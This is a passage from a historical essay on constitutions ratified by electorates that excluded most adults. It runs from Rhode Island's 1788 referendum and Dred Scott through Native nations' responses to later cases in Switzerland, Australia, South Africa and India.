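Because the lists give names, Herndon and Murray could match voters to tax or property records. They did this for seven towns with good records and compared the average wealth of the men who voted yes with that of the men who voted no. In all seven, the yes voters were richer on average. The difference was statistically significant in five, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it.

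| Town | Votes, yes–no | Record used | Average yes voter | Average no voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exeter | 6–142 | 1787 tax | 84 shillings | 54 shillings |
| Hopkinton | 33–95 | 1788 tax | £5.90 | £2.84 |
| Little Compton | 63–57 | 1798 tax | $2.44 | $1.88 |
| Portsmouth | 12–60 | 1783 property value | £1,405 | £407 |
| Tiverton | 23–92 | 1788 tax | 129 shillings | 49 shillings |

The other two towns, Jamestown and Middletown, had five and six yes voters, too few for a useful test. Tiverton's records are the most detailed because they separate the tax on land and houses from the tax on personal property such as livestock, goods, cash and enslaved people. The average yes voter there paid nearly six times as much tax on personal property as the average no voter, and nearly three times as much on land and houses.

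The comparison is uncertain because Exeter's result depends on six men and Little Compton's tax list dates from ten years after the vote. The boycott could also have distorted it. Men voted aloud, and Herndon and Murray suggest that only Federalists who felt secure in their towns may have dared to vote, while poorer ones stayed home. If so, the men who voted yes were richer than Federalists in general.

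Richer men tended to support the Constitution more than their neighbors did, but this pattern also disappears when whole towns are compared. Outside Newport and Providence, a town's average wealth in land and houses had almost no relation to its support for the Constitution. The correlation between the towns' rankings by wealth and by support was 0.019, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

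This makes it unlikely that Rhode Island's property test kept out many supporters of the Constitution. The effect of a wider franchise elsewhere is harder to judge. Klarman (2011), in *The Founding Revisited*, notes that people of all classes in the largest cities supported the Constitution almost universally. A wider franchise might have added votes against it from poor farmers and votes for it from poor dockworkers.

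### Delegates did not represent equal numbers of people

Every other state decided by convention, as Rhode Island eventually did too, so the result also depended on how many delegates each district had. In New York, by Beard's figures, Albany County had one delegate for every 10,845 inhabitants and Richmond County (Staten Island) had one for every 1,917, which gave a resident of Staten Island more than five times the representation of a resident of Albany County.

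South Carolina had the most extreme apportionment. Its convention used the state legislature's distribution of seats, which favored the coast. The coastal districts of Charleston, Beaufort and Georgetown had 143 delegates, while the backcountry had 93, though it had about four times as many white inhabitants. The coast voted 121 to 16 for ratification and the backcountry 57 to 28 against, so the Constitution passed by 149 to 73.

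According to the South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Ratification of the U.S. Constitution*, the delegates who voted no represented about 52 per cent of the population, those who voted yes about 39 per cent, and those who did not vote about 9 per cent. The entry does not define "the population", and the percentages could be very different depending on whether it includes enslaved people, who made up more than two in five of the state's inhabitants.

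A rough calculation can show whether the white population or the total population fits. Beard quotes figures from 1794 that put the white population at 28,694 on the coast and 120,902 in the backcountry. Dividing these by the number of delegates from each region gives about 200 white people per coastal delegate and 1,300 per backcountry delegate. The 1790 census counted about 108,000 free and enslaved people on the coast and 141,000 in the backcountry, or about 750 and 1,500 per delegate.

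| | In favor | Opposed | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| Published shares of "the population" | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| White inhabitants only | 41% | 52% | 8% |
| All inhabitants, free and enslaved | 54% | 40% | 7% |

The published shares are close to the results for white inhabitants and far from those for all inhabitants, so they almost certainly leave out enslaved people. Including enslaved people changes the majority from no to yes, because most of them lived on the coast, where nearly all the delegates voted yes. This does not show that enslaved South Carolinians supported the Constitution. They had no part in choosing the delegates, many of whom had an interest in keeping them enslaved. The 52 per cent does not measure opinion either, since it counts everyone in a district, including women and children, on the side its delegates took.

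Klarman writes that South Carolina's coastal districts contained "fewer than 29,000 people", but that figure counts only white inhabitants. The comparison with the backcountry is still a fair measure of how unequally the state treated white voters. Aedanus Burke, an opponent of ratification, complained that four fifths of the people detested the Constitution. The South Carolina Encyclopedia supports the more modest claim that the Constitution's opponents represented a majority of the white population.

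Charles Roll's 1969 study of apportionment in all thirteen conventions, on which Klarman draws, showed that unequal districts helped the Federalists most in South Carolina, and to a lesser degree in New York and Rhode Island. They helped the Antifederalists in several other states, though generally not enough to affect the outcome.

Rhode Island's convention ratified in May 1790 by 34 votes to 32. Herndon and Murray report Roll's calculation that the delegates in favor represented 44.1 per cent of the population and those against 51.4 per cent. Just before the final vote, William Peckham of Middletown, who had voted no in the referendum, resigned as a delegate. Elisha Barker, who had voted yes, replaced him. If Peckham had stayed and voted no again, the convention would have tied.

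In New York the Antifederalists won a large majority of the seats despite the unequal districts. In the seven counties for which Beard gives totals for both sides, the leading Antifederalists received about 11,400 votes and the leading Federalists about 9,300, a split of 55 to 45. Beard nevertheless calls the popular vote "overwhelmingly against" ratification. The convention ratified by 30 to 27 because enough Antifederalist delegates changed sides. Ten states had already ratified, so Klarman thinks the delegates were really deciding whether New York would join a union that was going ahead without it.

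Massachusetts ratified by 187 to 168 and Virginia by 89 to 79. If a total of eighteen delegates who voted yes in these two states and New York had voted no, all three would have rejected the Constitution. Klarman considers it "anybody's guess" whether a national referendum would have approved it.

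## Members without a vote: the reasons given for leaving people out

By the rough figures above, about seven in ten American adults had no right to vote for delegates to the ratifying conventions. Men who believed that government rests on consent needed a reason to exclude them. Some argued that women, the poor and the enslaved had no independent will to express, and others that the men who did vote could act for everyone else.

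### The independence argument

In May 1776 John Adams wrote to James Sullivan, a Massachusetts lawyer who wanted men without property to have a say in the laws. Adams agreed that "the only moral Foundation of Government is the Consent of the People", but he asked how far the principle went. Hardly anyone proposed to ask women or children for their consent, and he thought the reasons for leaving them out applied to poor men too. Men with no property, he wrote, were "too dependent upon other Men to have a Will of their own". He expected them to vote as they were told by whoever fed, clothed and employed them, so that giving them the vote would in practice give their employers extra votes.

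In the 1760s, Blackstone explained property tests as a way to exclude people "esteemed to have no will of their own". The same argument appeared in 1778 in the *Essex Result*, a pamphlet in which towns in Essex County, Massachusetts, objected to a draft state constitution. Theophilus Parsons, its main author, held that all members of the state could vote unless they lacked "sufficient discretion" or had no will of their own. He thought that minors and women lacked discretion and that slaves had no wills. He added that it was absurd to speak of slaves as members of a free government, and wished that America had no slaveholders.

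Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania brought the argument to the Philadelphia convention in August 1787, when he proposed that only freeholders should elect the House of Representatives. He said men without property would sell their votes to the rich. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut replied that every man who paid a tax should be able to vote for the representative who would levy and spend it. Only Delaware supported Morris's proposal.

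Morris and Adams had reason to worry, since a tenant who had to vote aloud and could lose his farm for the wrong vote was not free to choose. But that was a better reason to make his vote secret than to deny him one. New York's constitution of 1777 had already promised a trial of paper ballots, because many people thought ballots would better protect "the liberty and equal freedom of the people".

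Property was also a poor measure of independence. A landowner deep in debt might have to please his creditor, while a skilled carpenter with no land could find another employer. Adams admitted that any line would be rough, but argued that the law had to draw one, as it did with the voting age, even though a man a few days short of 21 is no less capable than one who has just reached it. The comparison is weak, because anyone who lives long enough turns 21, while a laborer might work all his life and never own land. Adams wanted to make land easy to acquire so that most men would eventually qualify, which partly answers this objection.

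Adams mentioned women mainly as a warning. If Sullivan gave the vote to men without property, he wrote, he would have to give it to women too, since women generally had "as good Judgment, and as independent Minds". The same comparison could equally support giving both groups the vote. Dependence also does not explain why a widow who lived on her own land could not vote. Adams and Parsons therefore gave other reasons for excluding women, including their delicacy, their domestic duties and their inexperience in public affairs. Parsons denied that women had weaker minds. But women were inexperienced largely because they had been excluded, so their inexperience was a bad reason to keep excluding them.

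The argument that dependent people had no will of their own is circular when the law itself creates the dependence. Coverture gave a husband control of his wife's property, and her lack of property then counted as evidence that she had no will of her own. An enslaved man who obeyed his owner because the owner could whip or sell him could still have a firm opinion about whether he should be free.

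In the same August debate, Madison said he expected that most Americans would one day own no property. They would then either combine against those who did or, more probably, become "the tools of opulence & ambition". Only the second danger fits the argument that men without property had no will of their own. If poor men could combine to outvote the rich, they did have one, and a property test would protect property owners from their votes.

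### Virtual representation

The other argument was that the voters would look after the interests of people without a vote. This was virtual representation, and Americans knew it well because Britain had used it against them. In 1765 Thomas Whately, a Treasury official who had helped draft the Stamp Act, defended Parliament's right to tax the colonies. He admitted that the colonists elected no members of Parliament, but said that nine tenths of the people of Britain did not either. He wrote that all of them were "virtually represented" because each member sat for the whole nation, not just his own voters.

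Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, replied without rejecting the theory. He argued that a British man with no vote had some protection, because a tax that hurt him would also hurt his voting neighbors and the members of Parliament who passed it. The colonists had no such protection. A tax on America might cost English voters nothing, and might even be popular with them because it lightened their own taxes. James Otis of Massachusetts was less patient with the theory. When defenders of Parliament pointed out that Manchester, Birmingham and Sheffield had no members either, he answered that "they ought to be" represented.

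Under the test in Dulany's reply, a voter is a credible proxy for someone else if the decision affects them both in the same way, so that he cannot harm her without harming himself. He also has to know something about her situation. Edmund Burke defended some forms of virtual representation, but when he argued for giving Irish Catholics the vote in 1792, he added that it could not last long without a basis in actual representation. If no member of a group can vote, its supposed proxies have little reason to find out what its members want.

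A husband's vote can represent his wife's interests on one question but not on another. Suppose a village votes on a tax of £1 on every house. A husband who votes for the tax will pay it out of money that also supports his wife, so his vote is reasonable evidence of what suits them both. The village then votes on whether husbands should control their wives' wages. If his wife earns £10 a year, he would gain control of that money and she would lose it, so their interests conflict.

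Hannah Corbin, a Virginia widow, complained in 1778 that she had to pay taxes but could not vote. Her brother Richard Henry Lee, a member of Congress, replied with much the same argument that Dulany had accepted for non-voters in Britain. He said that voters and their representatives paid the same rate of tax on their property as she did, and that this was "the widow's security". This was a fair answer about a land tax, but Lee did not think it settled the matter. He also told her that he would agree to let widows and unmarried women with land vote.

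The argument that a husband's vote could represent his wife's interests is stronger for the federal Constitution than for most laws. The Constitution dealt mainly with national taxes, trade and defense, and left marriage to the states. A farmer and his wife would usually gain or lose together from a federal tariff. But they could still disagree about whether the new government would be dangerous, and her opinion counted only if she could persuade him.

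Husbands represented their wives poorly on the law of marriage itself. In March 1776 Abigail Adams asked her husband John to limit the power of husbands in the country's new laws, and warned that women would not feel bound by laws in which they had "no voice, or Representation". He treated her request as a joke, answering that men knew better than to repeal "our Masculine systems". He wrote his letter to Sullivan six weeks after that reply.

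Voters represented the interests of poor men who couldn't vote better on some questions than on others. The Constitution barred the states from issuing paper money and from passing laws that weakened contracts, which favored creditors over debtors. Many farmers who could vote were in debt, so they shared an interest with poor men who owed money. Rhode Island's government had issued paper money to help debtors, and most voters there opposed the Constitution. But a landless sailor who hoped that a stronger government would revive trade had no reason to trust those farmers. New York let such men vote, but in most other states nobody recorded what they thought.

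No version of the argument holds for enslaved people. The Constitution protected the import of slaves until 1808, required the return of people who escaped, and counted three fifths of the enslaved population when it divided seats in the House of Representatives, so slave states gained seats by holding more people in slavery. Dulany's objection that English voters might profit from a tax on the colonies applies more strongly to slaveholders who voted on the Constitution, because they were already profiting from the people for whom they supposedly acted.

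### Taney and Curtis on who made the Constitution

A defender of slavery could avoid this problem by denying that Black Americans were members of the political community. The Supreme Court did so in 1857. Dred Scott, an enslaved man in Missouri, sued for his freedom because he had lived with his owner in places where slavery was illegal. The federal court had jurisdiction only if he was a citizen of Missouri. Chief Justice Roger Taney's opinion, excerpted in Teaching American History's *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, held that no descendant of enslaved Africans, even if free, could be a citizen in the constitutional sense.

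Taney treated "people of the United States" and "citizens" as two names for one body, the sovereign people who had made the Constitution. He argued that the founding generation had not counted Black Americans as part of it. As evidence, he cited a 1717 Maryland law under which a free Black person who married a white person became a slave, and a 1705 Massachusetts law that ordered a severe whipping for any Black person who struck a white one. He also relied on the Constitution's clauses about the slave trade and people who escaped slavery. He concluded that the citizens of the states had made the government for themselves and their descendants, "but for no one else".

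Taney had to explain why the Declaration of Independence nevertheless said that all men are created equal. He admitted that the words seemed to cover "the whole human family". But if they did, the conduct of the men who signed them would have been "utterly and flagrantly inconsistent" with their principles, and he thought these men too honorable for that. This is a weak argument, since honorable people often fall short of what they profess, and some slaveholders of the time admitted that they did.

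Justice Benjamin Curtis looked at who could vote. His opinion, reprinted in *The Dissent of Justices Benjamin Curtis and John McLean in Dredd Scott*, names five states where free Black men could vote on the same terms as other citizens: New Hampshire, Massachusetts, New York, New Jersey and North Carolina. Keyssar's tables suggest ten, though his argument required only one. Curtis quoted a North Carolina judge, William Gaston, who had called it "a matter of universal notoriety" that free men voted there regardless of color until the state changed its constitution. Curtis also found that Congress had rejected a racial limit in June 1778, when South Carolina's delegates moved to insert the word "white" into the clause of the Articles of Confederation that gave each state's free inhabitants rights in the others. Two states voted for the motion, eight against, and one was divided.

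Justice Benjamin Curtis concluded in his Dred Scott dissent that Black voters were among the people who established the Constitution, and that it would be strange if the document took away the citizenship of people who had helped to make it. He inferred that they had voted on ratification, writing that they "doubtless did act" on the question, but his legal argument required only that they had the right to vote.

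Taney answered this evidence by writing that a state could let people vote who were not its citizens, and that some states did so with foreigners. This may be true, but it does not support his claim about who made the Constitution. If a free Black man in North Carolina cast a lawful vote for a delegate, he took part in making it, whether or not Taney considered him a citizen.

The two justices agreed that a citizen need not have a vote. Taney wrote that women and minors belonged to the "political family" even though they could not vote. Curtis described the voters of 1787–1790 as acting "in behalf of themselves and all other citizens of that State". The table shows how their theories classify the main groups.

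| Group at ratification | Taney | Curtis |
|---|---|---|
| White men with the vote | Citizens | Citizens who acted for themselves and for others |
| White women, and white men without enough property | Citizens without a vote | Citizens for whom the voters acted |
| Free Black people in states that recognized them as citizens | Not citizens | Citizens, some of them voters |
| Free Black people in other states | Not citizens | Not citizens |
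| Enslaved people | Not citizens | Not citizens |

In the invented community of 1,000 people, 360 adults had no vote. Curtis's theory covers only 260 of them, the 200 free women and the 60 free men without a freehold. The other 100 were enslaved, and nobody acted for them even in theory, although the constitution would bind them more harshly than anyone else.

Curtis also thought each state could decide which of the free people born there were its citizens, so a state could make "the people" smaller by passing a law. He accepted that free Black people born in some states were not citizens. In his view, an enslaved man whose owner took him from a slave state to a free one and released him there would not become a citizen either, because he had not been born in the free state.

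It is also unclear what entitled the voters to act for other citizens. Curtis says state law qualified them. The law also lets a guardian act for a child, but a court can remove a guardian who abuses the position, while a woman in 1788 could not remove the men who voted on her behalf. Curtis was deciding whether Scott could sue, so he needed to show only that a free Black American could be a citizen. Anyone who uses his theory to argue that women consented to the Constitution still has to show that the voters shared women's interests or had some other authority to speak for them.

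### Minor v. Happersett

The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 overturned Taney's ruling on citizenship. It made citizens of all persons born in the United States and subject to its jurisdiction, and barred the states from abridging citizens' "privileges or immunities". Virginia Minor, a women's suffrage leader in Missouri, argued that voting was one of these privileges. In 1872 she tried to register in St. Louis, and the registrar, Reese Happersett, refused because Missouri gave the vote only to men. As a married woman she could not sue alone, so her husband Francis, a lawyer, joined the suit.

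The Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously in 1875. Chief Justice Morrison Waite agreed that Minor was a citizen and said that women had been citizens even before the Fourteenth Amendment. But he wrote that citizenship meant "membership of a nation, and nothing more". A member owed the nation allegiance and received its protection in return, but membership did not include the right to vote.

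Waite's main evidence was the original states' voting rules at the founding. He found that none had let all its citizens vote, and that only New Jersey had let women vote. If the framers had meant to give every citizen the vote, he reasoned, they would have said so plainly, because doing so would have changed the law in every state.

This is good evidence of what the founders understood by citizenship, but it doesn't show that they were right to separate it from voting. Waite did not say that they were. If the law was wrong, he wrote, someone other than the Court would have to change it. But the Court now cited women's exclusion from the vote for the states' ratifying conventions as a reason Missouri could continue to deny them the vote.

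### Native nations as separate peoples

Unlike women or poor men, most Native people did not claim to be members of the American political community. Even Taney described them as free and independent peoples with their own governments. The Constitution left "Indians not taxed" out of the population count that decided each state's seats in the House. Some Native people lived under state law and paid taxes, and they were closer to being excluded members.

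Ablavsky and Allread (2023), in *We the (Native) People*, estimate that at least 150,000 Native people lived within the borders the United States claimed, on homelands that made up about half its territory. Before the Revolution, treaties and shared customs governed Native nations' dealings with the British. Both sides were supposed to negotiate through recognized leaders and transfer land only with a nation's general consent. Ablavsky and Allread call these rules the "diplomatic constitution". Britain ignored them in 1783, when it handed the land to the United States in a peace treaty that no Native nation had helped to negotiate.

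For a time, the line between ally and member was not entirely fixed. Bilder (2021), in *Without Doors*, describes a 1778 treaty that allowed the Delaware Nation to form and head a state that included other nations and had "a representation in Congress". The 1785 Treaty of Hopewell gave the Cherokee the right to send a deputy to Congress "whenever they think fit". What the deputy could have done there is uncertain. A Supreme Court justice argued in 1831 that the deputy could not have sat as a delegate.

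In June 1787, while the Constitutional Convention was meeting, deputies from three Native nations arrived in Philadelphia. Sconetoyah represented the Cherokee and Muckleshamingo the Chickasaw. Tobocah represented the Choctaw and came with a woman the newspapers called his queen. They were on their way to Congress in New York to complain that white settlers were taking land protected by the Hopewell treaties. Sconetoyah also carried a message from his mother, Katteuha, the most important female political leader of the Cherokee. She could address Congress on behalf of her people at a time when almost no woman in the United States could vote.

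The deputies never reached New York. Benjamin Franklin and Henry Knox, the secretary at war, told them that Congress was not in session, promised them justice and sent them home with gifts. They left in early July. Within days Congress had a quorum again, and it passed the Northwest Ordinance, which organized the land north of the Ohio River for white settlement. Bilder suspects that these events were connected, since Knox had invested in a company that wanted land there, but the evidence is circumstantial.

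Bilder also argues that the visit ensured that the Constitution gave the national government, not the states, the power to make treaties with Native nations. On 19 June, the day after Tobocah's party arrived, Madison told the convention that Georgia had broken the Articles of Confederation by making war and treaties with Native nations on its own. The timing suggests a connection, but Madison had already listed Georgia's conduct among the faults of the Articles that spring, so the visit may only have given him a good moment to raise it.

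Native nations had no formal vote on the Constitution, but the new government wanted their approval because it was too weak to control the land it claimed. The Constitution's supporters had told white voters during the state elections that a stronger government would protect them from Indian attacks, and now told Native leaders that it would protect Native people from white settlers. In 1789 Cherokee representatives wrote to George Washington that they were glad Congress had "got new powers". They hoped the states could no longer undo Congress's promises.

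The best record of Native leaders arguing about these promises among themselves comes from Hendrick Aupaumut, a Mohican leader whom the United States sent to negotiate in the Ohio country in 1792. He told the nations there that the new government had better laws and could enforce them. He also praised its elections, saying that 30,000 people chose one representative, who would therefore be honest and wise. His listeners doubted that this government could control the settlers. Big Cat, a Lenape leader, answered that if the government had this power, it should prove it by removing the forts from their land. Aupaumut wrote his account for American officials and admitted in it that he had kept quiet about how New Yorkers had cheated his own people.

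Native nations responded to the United States in different ways. The Muscogee signed a treaty in 1790 that guaranteed their borders, although many Muscogee rejected it and kept raiding American settlements. Part of the Chickasaw Nation became a close ally of the United States. Many Haudenosaunee moved to British Canada, where more than 1,800 people settled on the Grand River. Most nations of the Ohio country and the Great Lakes went to war. In 1793 American negotiators offered them a large payment for land that settlers had occupied. The nations suggested that the United States instead give the money to the settlers and move them off the land.

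Ablavsky and Allread call this the Native ratification debate and conclude that most Native peoples probably rejected the Constitution. The comparison with ratification is useful because it shows that Native leaders understood the new government and had their own views about it. The comparison is inexact, however, because a nation that signs a treaty with a foreign government does not agree to be governed by it. Even the Muscogee treaty was therefore not a vote to join the United States. Ablavsky and Allread also acknowledge that opposition to the Constitution cannot be separated from opposition to the United States itself.

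The refusals had no legal effect. In 1795, after an American army defeated the Ohio confederacy and Britain abandoned it, its leaders signed a treaty that gave up much of what is now Ohio. Votes in American elections would not have resolved the Ohio nations' complaint, because they objected to being forced into the political community by the United States, whereas a poor man or a free woman could object to having no voice within it.

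The Treaty of New Echota shows how little approval the United States sometimes required from another people. In 1835 a group of seventy-five, by Ablavsky and Allread's count, signed away all Cherokee land east of the Mississippi without authorization from the Cherokee government. The treaty's signers were about one in 200 Cherokee, while petitions against it collected more than 15,000 signatures, nearly as many as there were Cherokee. A Cherokee delegation compared it to a treaty signed by twenty random Americans and enforced against the whole United States. The Senate approved the treaty by a single vote, and in 1838 the army began to force the Cherokee west.

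By then the Cherokee had their own written constitution, adopted in 1827, a year after the Choctaw adopted theirs. Allread (2026), in *Indigenous Constitutionalism*, counts about 230 constitutions of Native nations in force today and describes resistance to incorporation into the United States as a defining feature of the tradition. The Cherokee constitution opens in the name of "the people of the Cherokee Nation" and borrows much of its preamble from the American one. But it gave the vote only to free men who were not of African descent, so Cherokee women and the people some Cherokee enslaved had no vote either.

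## Later constitutions approved by part of the population

Over the century and a half after the Cherokee wrote their constitution, many other countries and states adopted constitutions on which most adults had no vote. Reformers in Rhode Island in 1841 and the United States Congress in 1867 each created a new electorate, as New York had done in 1788, rather than leaving the decision to the men who could already vote. A narrow electorate could still produce a constitution with a broad franchise. India's Constituent Assembly rested on a franchise that covered little more than a quarter of adults, but it gave all adults the vote.

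In the table, "Coloured" is the official South African term for people of mixed ancestry.

| Constitution | Who set the rules for approval | Who had no say | What the new text did for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 1848 | The cantons | Women | Left them without a vote |
| Australia, 1898–1900 | The colonial parliaments | Women in four of six colonies; most Aboriginal people | Protected the women who already had the vote; left Aboriginal people out of population counts |
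| South Africa, 1909 | The colonial governments and parliaments | Women; nearly all men who were not white | Kept a limited vote in one province; barred them from Parliament |
| South Africa, 1983 | The white Parliament | Everyone who was not white | Gave Coloured and Indian people minor chambers, and Black people nothing |
| India, 1949 | The British government | Nearly three quarters of adults | Gave them the vote |
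| Rhode Island, 1841 | Reformers without legal authority | Women and Black men | Promised a later vote on Black suffrage |
| Ten southern states, 1867–1869 | Congress | Women and some former Confederates | Left women without a vote |
| Alabama, 1901 | The state legislature | Women | Left them without a vote, and took it from most Black men |
| Mississippi, 1890, and Virginia, 1902 | The conventions | All voters, at the final stage | Took the vote from most Black men |

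### Switzerland

The Swiss constitution of 1848 followed a short civil war in which the liberal cantons, or member states, defeated an alliance of Catholic conservative ones. The Diet, an assembly of cantonal delegates, drafted the constitution to turn a loose league into a federal state, then asked each canton to accept or reject it. The recorded vote that summer was 145,584 to 54,320 in favor. Counting half-cantons as halves, fifteen and a half cantons accepted and six and a half refused.

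The Diet left the procedure to the cantons. Fribourg's parliament accepted the constitution without asking the voters, and Lucerne counted men who stayed at home as voting yes, so the national total is not an exact count of supporters. The recorded yes votes equaled about 6 per cent of a population of 2.4 million, more than twice the share that Beard's guess implies for the American Constitution. In September the Diet declared the constitution in force in every canton, including those that had voted no, whereas American states that did not ratify could stay out.

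No canton let women vote. The new constitution gave the federal vote to "every Swiss" aged 20 or over whom cantonal law did not exclude, and officials took this to mean men. It also declared all Swiss equal before the law, a clause kept in the 1874 constitution that replaced it. In 1887 Emilie Kempin-Spyri, the first Swiss woman with a doctorate in law, relied on that clause when she asked to appear in court. The Federal Supreme Court rejected her reading, which it called as novel as it was bold.

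Changing the Swiss constitution required a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, so women needed the consent of the men who had excluded them. Men rejected women's suffrage by about two to one in 1959 and approved it by about two to one in 1971.

Another exclusion ended sooner. The 1848 constitution guaranteed only Christians the right to settle anywhere in Switzerland, but in January 1866 voters extended this right to Jews by 170,032 to 149,401. Of the nine proposals put to voters that day, only this one won a majority of both voters and cantons. Foreign pressure helped, because an 1864 treaty had given French Jews in Switzerland a freedom that Swiss Jews still lacked.

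### Australia

Australia's six colonies voted on a federal constitution between 1898 and 1900. Each colonial parliament gave the vote to the people who could already elect its lower house. Women could vote in only two of the colonies. South Australia had enfranchised them in 1894, so they voted there on the first draft in 1898 and on an amended one in 1899. Western Australia enfranchised women in 1899, in time for its referendum the next year.

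| Colony | Final vote | Yes | No | Could women vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia | April 1899 | 65,990 | 17,053 | Yes |
| New South Wales | June 1899 | 107,420 | 82,741 | No |
| Tasmania | July 1899 | 13,437 | 791 | No |
| Victoria | July 1899 | 152,653 | 9,805 | No |
| Queensland | September 1899 | 38,488 | 30,996 | No |
| Western Australia | July 1900 | 44,800 | 19,691 | Yes |

About 23 per cent of South Australia's inhabitants voted in 1899, compared with 14 per cent in New South Wales. The ballot was secret, so nobody knows whether women voted differently from men.

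The parliaments could also decide how much approval was enough. In 1898 New South Wales voted for the first draft by 71,595 to 66,228, but its parliament had required at least 80,000 yes votes, so the draft failed. The colonial premiers then negotiated changes, and the revised draft went to the voters in 1899.

South Australian women influenced the Australian constitution because they already had the vote. Their colony's delegates to the drafting convention of 1897–1898 tried and failed to write votes for women into the constitution, but they could warn that South Australian women would vote against a union that took away their voting rights. The convention accepted a weaker clause, section 41, which barred the federal parliament from denying a federal vote to any adult who could vote for the lower house of a state. Section 41 also made a uniform franchise more likely, since it would have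 been awkward for women to vote in federal elections in some states but not in others. In 1902 the new parliament gave white women in every state the federal vote.

The same act excluded almost all Aboriginal people. Queensland and Western Australia barred Aboriginal people who did not own land. The other four colonies had no law against Aboriginal men voting, and South Australia had none against Aboriginal women voting either, but officials rarely enrolled them. Exceptions included the Point McLeay mission in South Australia, where Aboriginal men and women voted in the 1890s. Section 41 should have protected such voters after 1902, but officials read it as covering only people who had been on a state roll when the federation began.

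Aboriginal people had no comparable influence on the constitution, which excluded them from population counts and from the federal parliament's power to make special laws for particular races.

The British Parliament, not the referendums, made the constitution law, in an act that received royal assent on 9 July 1900, three weeks before Western Australians voted. The act's preamble therefore lists the people of only five colonies as having agreed to unite.

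### South Africa

Four British colonies in southern Africa formed a union a decade later, with much less consultation. The colonies sent thirty voting delegates, all white men, to a convention that met in 1908 and 1909. Three colonial parliaments approved the draft without a popular vote. Natal, which had more than a million people, approved it in a referendum by 11,121 votes to 3,701. The British Parliament then enacted the constitution, and the Union began on 31 May 1910.

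The franchise for those parliaments varied by colony. The Transvaal and the Orange River Colony let only white men vote. Natal's rules in practice excluded nearly everyone except white men. The Cape Colony gave the vote to any man who could write his name, address and occupation and met a property or wage test, and about 15 per cent of its registered voters were not white. Those non-white voters had some indirect influence on the Cape parliament's approval, but none of them sat in the convention.

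Black leaders met in Bloemfontein in March 1909 to object to the draft. A delegation then went to London to ask the British Parliament to amend it. The delegation included Walter Rubusana and John Tengo Jabavu, two Black leaders from the Cape, and Abdullah Abdurahman, who led the main Coloured political organization. Several British politicians regretted the racial clauses, but Parliament passed the bill without removing them. In the 1902 treaty that ended the South African War, Britain had promised to postpone the question of African voting until the former Boer republics governed themselves, when white voters would decide it.

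The constitution allowed only men "of European descent" to sit in the Union's Parliament. Each province kept its own voting rules, and taking the vote from men in the Cape because of their race required a two-thirds majority of both houses sitting together. This protection therefore depended on a Parliament to which the protected voters could not elect one of their own. Parliament reached that majority in 1936 and moved Black voters in the Cape to a separate roll. It did the same to Coloured voters in 1956, after the government had enlarged the Senate to secure the majority.

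In 1983 the South African government asked only white voters, from a group that made up about one-sixth of the population, to approve a new constitution. They approved it on 2 November by 1,360,223 votes to 691,577. The constitution gave Coloured and Indian people their own chambers of Parliament, with 85 and 45 elected and appointed members respectively, compared with 178 in the white chamber. It gave no chamber to Black people, who were the large majority of the population. When the chambers disagreed, a council with a built-in white majority could settle the dispute.

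The no vote of about one third is hard to interpret, because the Conservative Party opposed the plan for conceding too much and the liberal Progressive Federal Party opposed it for conceding too little. The response of Coloured and Indian people, whom the constitution partly included, is clearer. The government considered holding referendums for Coloured and Indian voters but never did. Opponents organized a boycott of the first elections to the Coloured and Indian chambers in August 1984, and only about 30 per cent of registered Coloured voters and 20 per cent of registered Indian voters took part. The government blamed intimidation, which may explain some of the abstention, but with turnout this low the new chambers had little claim to represent either group.

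### India

The British government also set the rules for choosing India's Constituent Assembly. In May 1946, a mission of British ministers conceded that election by all adults would be the best method but thought it would take too long, so it had the provincial legislatures choose most of the members. There was to be about one member for every million inhabitants, with separate seats for Muslims and Sikhs. The princely states, which Indian rulers governed under British supervision, were to have 93 of the 389 seats.

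In 1946, India's provincial legislatures chose most members of the Constituent Assembly. Voters had elected those legislatures the previous winter under a 1935 law that restricted the vote by property, tax payments or education. By the usual estimate, about 28 per cent of adults in the provinces qualified. The Muslim League, which wanted a separate state, stayed away from the Assembly, and after partition in August 1947 Pakistan had its own assembly. India's assembly then had about 300 members, most of them from the Congress party.

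Damodar Swarup Seth, a socialist member, objected in November 1948 that a body chosen in this way could not speak for the whole people. He wanted all adults to elect a new one. The Assembly carried on and adopted the constitution on 26 November 1949 without a referendum, though the preamble begins "We, the people of India".

Article 326 of India's constitution gave the vote to every citizen aged 21 or over, whatever their sex, caste, property or education. Most adults could not read. Alladi Krishnaswami Ayyar, one of the drafters, said the Assembly had acted with "abundant faith in the common man". Officials had begun compiling the new electoral rolls before the constitution was finished, and the rolls listed about 173 million people for the first general election in 1951–1952.

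Britain chose the narrow franchise of 1946, which the Assembly's members had opposed for years. The Congress party had demanded votes for all adults since the 1920s and had built its movement among people who could not vote. An assembly chosen under the same franchise but with different commitments could have kept the property test. Adopting adult suffrage answered part of Seth's objection by giving the people he thought unrepresented the vote he wanted for them, but it does not show that they had authorized the other 394 articles.

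### Rhode Island, 1841–1843

In each of these cases, a government that already held power decided who could approve the constitution. In Rhode Island the challengers did it.

Rhode Island wrote no constitution during the Revolution. It kept its royal charter of 1663, which let the legislature set the franchise and had no amendment procedure. The legislature required voters to own land worth $134, with an exception for eldest sons. As factories grew and fewer men owned farms, the share of white male citizens who could vote fell from nearly 80 per cent in the Revolutionary period to 40 per cent by 1840, according to Providence College's *Dorr Rebellion Documentary Transcript* (2026). The legislature had also limited the vote to white men in 1822, as BlackPast's *Rhode Island Constitution of 1842* records.

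After years of failed petitions, the Rhode Island Suffrage Association decided to act without the legislature. Thomas Wilson Dorr, a lawyer and former legislator, became its leader. According to the history journal Commonplace, his followers believed the Declaration of Independence gave a majority the right to replace an outdated government. The association called on every adult male American citizen with a year's residence to elect delegates to a "People's Convention".

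The call did not mention race. When Black men arrived to vote for delegates on 28 August 1841, association members were astonished and quickly moved to stop them, according to the City of Providence's *Recollection of Old Friends* (2026). Dorr argued at the convention that the movement could not claim equal rights and exclude Black men. The delegates voted 46 to 18 against removing "white" from the voting clause, but agreed to hold a referendum on the question after the new government took office. The final text, reproduced by the Rhode Island Historical Society, gave the vote to "every white male citizen" aged 21 or older who met the residence rules.

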